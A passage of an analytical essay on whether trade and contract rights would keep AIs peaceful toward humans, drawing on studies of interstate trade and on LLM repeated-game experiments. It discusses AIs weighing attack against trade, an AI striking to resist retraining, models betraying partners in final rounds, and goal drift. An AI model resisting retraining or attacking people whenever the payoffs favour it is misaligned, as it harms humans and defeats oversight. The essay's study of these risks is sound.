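Oneal and Russett tried to separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade. They checked whether past trade helps predict disputes after accounting for past disputes, and found that it does. They also report that a dispute reduces trade by only 8%, a substantially weaker effect than trade has on disputes. They consider this some evidence that trade reduces conflict, but far from decisive. The 8% figure may be low partly because companies had already left dangerous markets and so had little trade left to lose when a dispute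 broke out.

Other researchers estimated both effects at once, with conflicting results. Soo Yeon Kim, whose work Oneal and Russett describe, studied the period from 1950 to 1985 and found that trade affected conflict more than the reverse. In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found that disputes reduced trade, but that trade no longer reduced disputes once they accounted for this. Such estimates depend heavily on what researchers assume about the causes of trade and war. Nobody can assign trading partners to states at random, so although trade probably does reduce conflict, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

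### When one partner can replace another

Trade with a country gives a state a reason not to attack it, but trade with everyone else may do the opposite. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that a state with many other suppliers can afford to lose one. It then has less reason to make concessions in a dispute. They tested this with data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000, and used the results to estimate how much the growth of trade after 1970 had changed the risk of conflict. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they found:

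| Level of trade | Estimated chance of a military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries returned to its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world returned to its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both returned to their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Trade between neighbouring countries made conflict between them less likely, but their growing trade with the rest of the world more than cancelled this out. Overall, thirty years of globalisation raised their risk of conflict by about a fifth, roughly as much as erasing twenty years of peace between them would have. The effect was much smaller for countries further apart.

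The harmful effect of trade with the rest of the world held up in nearly every test that Martin and colleagues ran. The peaceful effect of trade between the two countries was less reliable and lost statistical significance in several versions. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries that fight each other. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on this second, less reliable effect.

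Other researchers disagree about how trade with the rest of the world affects conflict. The Cato Institute describes research in which countries more open to trade had fewer conflicts, perhaps because companies prefer peaceful partners and a war with one country can damage trade with others. Assadi expects a similar effect among AIs, since an AI that robbed humans might alarm every other property owner. Whether wider trade discourages an attack or makes one easier depends on how the attacker's other trading partners respond.

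Humans and AIs would live under the same governments, so civil wars may be a closer comparison than wars between states. In VoxEU's *Make trade not war?*, Martin describes research with Mayer and Thoenig that found trade deters severe civil conflicts but encourages less severe ones. If the same were true of AIs, contract rights might lead to more theft, sabotage and local violence but make either side less likely to try to destroy the other, which would be a good trade-off for human safety.

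### Expected trade and the invasion of Ukraine

A state that depends on trade has a reason to keep the peace only if it expects the trade to continue. Dale Copeland has developed this point since the 1990s and applied it to American foreign policy in the 2024 book *A World Safe for Commerce*. In Copeland's theory, a dependent state that expects to be cut off may attack to secure what it needs. In 1941 Japan depended heavily on American oil. After the United States cut off the supply, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

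This is relevant to how humans should punish AIs that break the rules. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous should lose its contract and property rights. For an AI that depends on humans for computing power, this would be much like an embargo. If the AI expected the penalty and was already able to fight, it might attack first. A smaller penalty, such as a fine or a temporary limit on its purchases, would leave it with future trade to protect.

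Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it was the European Union's largest supplier of imported gas, and some European governments had hoped that this trade would restrain it. The war shows that extensive trade with third countries is not enough to prevent an invasion. It is weaker evidence against the claim that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade with each other, because Russia's trade with Ukraine had already shrunk. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2013, but only about 5% in 2021, after it had annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. By then it had little trade with Ukraine to lose and a great deal with other countries, a combination that Martin and colleagues would consider dangerous.

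Russia's trading partners could have made the invasion less attractive by convincing Russia beforehand that they would stop trading with it. Germany suspended approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline only two days before the invasion, too late to affect the decision. Western governments later froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but several European countries kept buying Russian gas because they couldn't replace it quickly.

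Humans could face the same difficulty with an AI. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player, so in their model any attack ends all trade. But an AI that attacked one country might expect others to keep buying its medicines or software, especially if they couldn't get them elsewhere. Losing trade would then deter the AI only if countries agreed in advance to stop dealing with an attacker and had other suppliers, so that the threat was believable.

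### Towns, voters and inquisitors

Trade may also reduce violence between people who share a government. Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of South Asia compared towns that had been trading ports in the Middle Ages with other towns. Muslim merchants had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping, so Hindus in the ports gained from working with them. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were one-fifth as prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims as other towns, although their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were half as prone.

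Europeans had taken over much of the ocean trade two centuries before the first of these periods, which largely ended the Muslims' advantage. Jha attributes the lasting peace to local institutions that had grown up to support trade between the two groups. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for Salib and Goldstein, because it suggests that habits and institutions can outlast the economic advantage that produced them. But Jha also stresses that each group offered something the other could not easily copy, such as the Muslims' connections across the ocean. An AI, by contrast, might learn to do a human's job within months.

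*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) reports an experiment conducted before Israel's 2015 election. Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell part of their holdings each week and had incentives to follow the assets' performance. They answered political surveys separately, without knowing that the surveys were connected to the investments.

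| How participants voted | Control group | Change among those given assets |
|---|---|---|
| Parties sceptical of peace talks | 36% | Down 4 to 5 percentage points |
| Parties that wanted to restart the talks | 25% | Up 4 to 6 percentage points |

Participants who had sold their assets before election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still held them, so people were not simply voting to protect an investment. Participants had become more willing to make concessions for peace and expected more economic benefit from an agreement. The effect on voting intentions was still visible a year later.

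Because Jha and Shayo assigned the assets at random, their experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of states. But they did not test trade between the two sides. Israeli assets had about the same overall effect as Palestinian ones, and no participant had to do business with a Palestinian. The experiment shows that following financial markets can make people more aware of a conflict's costs. Similar awareness might make human voters more reluctant to start a war with AIs. A capable AI would presumably know the costs already, so it would learn less from following markets.

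Successful trade can also make people less safe, as it did for the wealthy merchants whom the Portuguese Inquisition singled out. Emmer, the historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote, writes that the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition. The church controlled about a third of the economy, the Inquisition was largely independent within the church, and it used the property it seized to find more victims. Portugal became poorer, but the Inquisition did not bear the loss.

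The case suggests that legal rights may not be enough. The merchants could already make contracts and own property, but the people who lost from the robbery had no power over the body that profited from it. An AI could be in the same position if a security agency or a former owner could seize its wealth on mere suspicion that it was dangerous. If the agency also kept what it seized, it would have a reason to target the richest AIs first.

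Merchants who could move their wealth abroad had some protection from their rulers. Gartzke and colleagues quote Montesquieu's observation that rulers had to govern more wisely once traders held "invisible wealth" they could send anywhere. An AI could move money even more easily, and perhaps copies of itself. That would protect it from unjust seizure, but it would also make its duties much harder for humans to enforce.

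### How far the comparison carries over to AIs

The three explanations of the commercial peace depend on different conditions:

| Condition | War forfeits trade | Trade as a signal | Lobbies for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | Only enough to make victory costly or uncertain | Not needed | Not needed |
| Partners who are hard to replace | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Different interests within each side | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
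| A shared interest in both sides surviving | Not needed, because trade can create one | Needed | Needed, at least among the lobbyists |

The statistics on states provide little evidence about very unequal opponents. Oneal and Russett note that overwhelming power also reduces conflict between states, probably because the weaker side gives in. The absence of war between a strong state and a weak trading partner therefore doesn't show that trade restrains the stronger one. The records also cover only disputes between recognised states, and those states nearly always survive. They leave out most colonial conquests, including that of Tasmania, where a stronger people nearly destroyed a weaker one.

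An AI that destroyed humanity would lose human trade forever, whereas states usually start trading again after they make peace. But the AI might also gain more from war than a state does. Norman Angell argued before the First World War that conquest was no longer profitable, because a modern economy produces little without the willing cooperation of its people. This is a good reason for one state not to conquer another. It would also apply to an AI that needed people to run what it captured, but not to one with enough robots to run everything itself.

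Whether trade restrains an AI also depends on what it can buy from other AIs. Suppose an AI gains 20 a year from trade with humans and would gain 800 from a successful attack. The yearly gains from trade are 2.5% of the gains from attacking, so if the AI's discount rate and the yearly chance that trade will end add up to 2%, it does better to keep the peace. But if other AIs could replace four-fifths of what it buys from humans, it would lose only 4 a year by going to war, or 0.5% of the gains from attacking, and would do better to attack. Humans couldn't judge their safety from the total volume of trade, because the AI might still trade with them as much as ever. They would need to know how much it would lose without them.

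Being easy to replace is a problem for AIs too. Competition between AIs would protect human customers from unreasonable terms, but it would also make each AI easier to do without. If fifty AIs made vaccines, humans could shut one down and hardly notice the difference. Each of those AIs would have reason to doubt that its customers' self-interest would protect it, and would have to rely more on the law.

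Signals are probably the easiest of the three mechanisms to reproduce. Suppose humans plan to retrain an AI and don't know how strongly it objects. Stopping the plan is worth 200 to an AI that would fight over it, but only 50 to one that would complain but accept it. If a month-long strike costs either AI 90 in lost income, only the first would strike to stop the plan. Humans would learn that the objection was serious while there was still time to negotiate. Today an AI has no income to give up, and its owner would probably treat a refusal to work as a fault and replace the system. Contract and property rights would give an AI income to lose and a lawful way to refuse work, so it could show how strongly it objects.

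A strike can show how strongly an AI objects to something, but not whether the AI will remain peaceful. A strike also helps only if both sides would rather settle than fight, and if neither uses the time to prepare an attack. Investors could provide another warning by selling shares in AI-run businesses when they expected trouble. Capital flight is costly to a government partly because investors can move their money somewhere safer, but in a worldwide war between humans and AIs, there might be nowhere safer.

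Trade with AIs would almost certainly create lobbies for peace among humans. Hospitals, manufacturers and investors that relied on AI partners would oppose an attack on them and would have reason to resist repealing the AIs' rights. This makes the human promise to respect those rights more believable than if only the AIs benefited from it. Whether similar lobbies would form among AIs depends on how many different goals the AIs have. Thousands of copies with the same goal would have no internal disagreement for trade to influence. If the AIs had separate goals and businesses, some might earn most of their income from humans and oppose a war.

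Papayoanou's warning also applies here. If an AI began to break its duties, the companies that depended on it might persuade a government to overlook the early violations, just as Europe's reliance on Russian gas made a firm response to Russia more expensive. Humans could reduce this danger by ensuring that no essential service relied on a single AI or on copies of one system. But this precaution would also make each AI easier to replace, so humans would lose less by attacking it and the AI would have less reason to trust them.

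## How people and AI models behave in repeated games

Researchers can rerun a game with different payoffs, which they can't do with a war. People and AI models have played many thousands of rounds of repeated games in experiments. The results partly test Salib and Goldstein's assumption that both sides know the payoffs and act on them rationally.

Many of these experiments use the same payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's sale without a court: 5 for cheating a partner who cooperates, 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and 0 for being cheated. With these payoffs, if a cheated partner never cooperates again, a player gains by cheating only when the game has a more than 50% chance of ending after each round.

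### Whether language models look ahead

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play short repeated games against each other, against simple strategies and against people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in games that required coordination. GPT-4 tended to keep defecting after a partner had defected even once.

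Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether a shorter future changes how models play. They ran tournaments with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. After each of five phases, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. Before every move, the language models learned the chance that the game would end after that round. The newer pair of models cooperated at these rates:

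| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when cheating became the rational choice, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance of the game ending but cooperated anyway, explaining that this might build trust. By the end of that tournament, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and none were copies of GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap in the last row is too large for that.

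Newer models also differ in how they respond to the expected length of a game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, varied the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as this chance rose, as theory suggests, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change their play.

Not reacting wasn't necessarily a mistake, since cooperation can be rational up to a 50% chance of the game ending. But Claude's strategy was easy to exploit. It retaliated after a partner cheated it, then returned to cooperation once both had cheated. A partner who always cheated would alternate between getting 5 and 1, averaging 3, which is no worse than cooperating. If the game might end at any time, always cheating is better than cooperating because the 5 comes first.

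People usually cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with five smaller models: Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi. People cooperated more when they kept the same opponent than when their opponents changed, but the models overall cooperated slightly less.

### When models know which round is last

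A known last round gives rational players a reason to cheat from the start, just as a foreseeable end to trade does. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know when the game would end kept cooperating 89–95% of the time through 15 rounds. This is consistent with rational play, but a game with a known end is a harder test.

When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cheated in the last round and in no other. The other four models never cheated at all. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found three very different patterns in ten-round games:

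| Model | Cooperation in early rounds | Cooperation in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 100% in round one | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round one, and above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

In repeated games with a known end, people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Cooperation among people and some models therefore often lasts longer than strict backward reasoning from the final round would predict. This is only mildly reassuring, because Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the one that critics of contract rights fear most: years of honest trade, then betrayal when nobody can retaliate. In these games, the victim of a betrayal loses a few points.

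Small changes in wording can also reverse a model's play. Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to cheating almost every time. If two copies played this way, the instruction would lower their scores from 3 points each per round to about 1. A model's cooperation rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an AGI would act on goals of its own.

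### Whether binding agreements raise joint payoffs

Before researchers tested contracts between language models, they tested them between simpler agents that learn by trial and error. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) let one agent propose a contract that moved rewards between agents depending on what they did. The contract took effect only if every agent accepted it.

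In their two-player example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 0 and the other gets −3. If the players agree that a cheater must pay the other 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one cheats. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other player does, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale that a court can enforce.

The learning agents found such agreements. In a version with eight players, each player gets 8 if all cooperate and 1 if all cheat. Agents that learned separately ended up cheating and earned a joint reward of 8, while agents with contracts reached the maximum of 64. Contracts also helped in a more complicated game where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, because the agents that ate the apples could agree to give another agent reward for cleaning.

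Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that rational players will always reach the highest joint reward if a single player proposes the contract and has a wide enough choice of contracts. But the proposer can keep the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. This would be a poor basis for peace between humans and AIs, because a side that doesn't benefit from trade can end it without loss.

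In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff if everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

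| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| Repeated games with changing partners and a record of past play | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A neutral program that plays for anyone who asks it to | 70% |
| Enforceable contracts | 80% |

When the models played repeatedly with the same partner, contracts recovered about half of what the models still lost. Contracts worked far better than records of past play did when partners changed, which supports Salib's view that reputation alone works poorly outside long relationships.

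Contracts lost nearly all of their advantage over repeated play when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. Repeated play with the same partner then reached 99%, and contracts reached almost 100%. Contracts may therefore matter most while some players are still bad at judging their own interests.

Two other results are less encouraging for Salib and Goldstein. The contracts divided the gains unevenly. One version of Gemini averaged 114% and Claude only 56%, partly because Claude was sometimes too generous. In a stag hunt, every arrangement except contracts got GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to leave humans and AIs in a stag hunt, so both sides would still need some other way to reach the peaceful equilibrium.

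Real contracts often require one side to perform long before the other, like the AI that invents a vaccine before it gets its computing power. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) presents a game with this problem. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and must give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to give up chips for a partner's later steps and then refuse.

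Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves. In some games they could negotiate a contract that the game enforced, which could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly when one player could finish alone but the other needed help. A powerful AI might be in the position of the player who can finish alone. One type of contract let the player who needed help offer part of its final score in return, which gave the other player a reason to cooperate.

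### People facing machines

A human trading partner may keep a promise partly because breaking it would feel wrong. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people show the same restraint toward machines. It compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, each of whom played a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game once, with either another person or an AI agent.

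In the trust game, the first player can stop immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Trusting earns the first player more on average than stopping if the chance that the second player shares is above 43%.

Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with people. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. In Japan, people cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The American result doesn't seem to come from expecting machines to cheat, because Karpus and colleagues found in earlier work that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans and exploited them anyway. If people in some countries don't feel guilty about exploiting AIs, AIs there would have to rely more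 on courts for protection.

People treat machines better when they can talk to them and will meet them again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

| Partner and communication | Share of rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
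| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% |

Without chat, people cooperated less than you would expect from the payoffs. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got 37 and the other player got 0. A player who cooperates until the other cheats can expect a total of 150 points against a partner with the same plan and 68 against one who always cheats. A player who always cheats can expect 105 and 85 against the same two partners. So cooperating is the better plan for anyone who thinks the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above 27%.

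Even where cooperation was clearly the safer choice, people cooperated only about half the time until they could talk. This suggests that humans and AIs may not find the peaceful equilibrium even if the payoffs favour it. It also supports Salib and Goldstein's hope that signals can help, since one conversation made cooperation common even though nothing enforced what the players said.

GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always cheated first. GPT-5.2 then retaliated for longer than people did. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish cheating only about half the time. If humans were equally lax about enforcing an AI's duties, the AI might learn to ignore those duties.

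### Adding a move that destroys the other player

None of these experiments lets one player destroy the other. A victim can usually retaliate in the next round, and even in a one-off game it loses very little. For example, the Japanese participants in the study by Karpus and colleagues could win a bonus of at most ¥200, or roughly $2. When contracts bind AI agents, the game itself enforces them, so no agent can attack the enforcer. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether players will make and keep small bargains, but not about whether the value of those bargains would keep a player from attacking.

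Researchers could add the missing option of an attack that ends the game. Suppose two AI agents earn 3 points each per round with enforceable contracts and 1 point each without them, and the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. Either agent can instead attack, which ends the game, adds 150 points to its own score and reduces the other's to zero. Continued peace is worth an expected 300 points with contracts and 100 without, so an agent that maximizes its expected score and has a peaceful partner should attack only if it has no contracts. If agents attacked equally often in both versions, that would be evidence against Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Points are a poor substitute for survival, but the game would test the choice between peace and attack, which their argument depends on.

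### Whether AI models keep the same goals

An AI has less reason to protect years of future trade if its goals may change before the gains arrive. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied how well AI agents kept to an assigned goal when faced with competing ones. Some tasks ran to more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents tended to drift further when a long task required them to adapt or when the researchers put them under pressure.

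Newer agents do better, but they can still pick up drift from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under direct pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often followed its example. An AI business would probably pass work between agents constantly, so one agent's drift could spread to others through the business's records.

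Goal drift makes an AI a less reliable trading partner, but it also makes the AI less able to trade honestly for years while planning an attack. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to hold a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk of deception. As agents get better at holding goals, they will become more like the far-sighted players in Salib and Goldstein's model, with more reason to value lasting trade and more ability to carry out a long plan against humans. However, both studies gave agents their goals in written instructions, and goals acquired in training might be more or less stable.

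Even if a model behaves consistently during a task, its replacement may cooperate more or less often. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, but GPT-5 Mini did so only 6% of the time and GPT-5 Nano less than 2%. Cooperation rose among Google's models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these experiments covered the strongest models of late 2026, and differences this large make it risky to assume that those models would play like their predecessors. A human business that signed a long contract with an AI could face the same problem if the developer then updated the AI.
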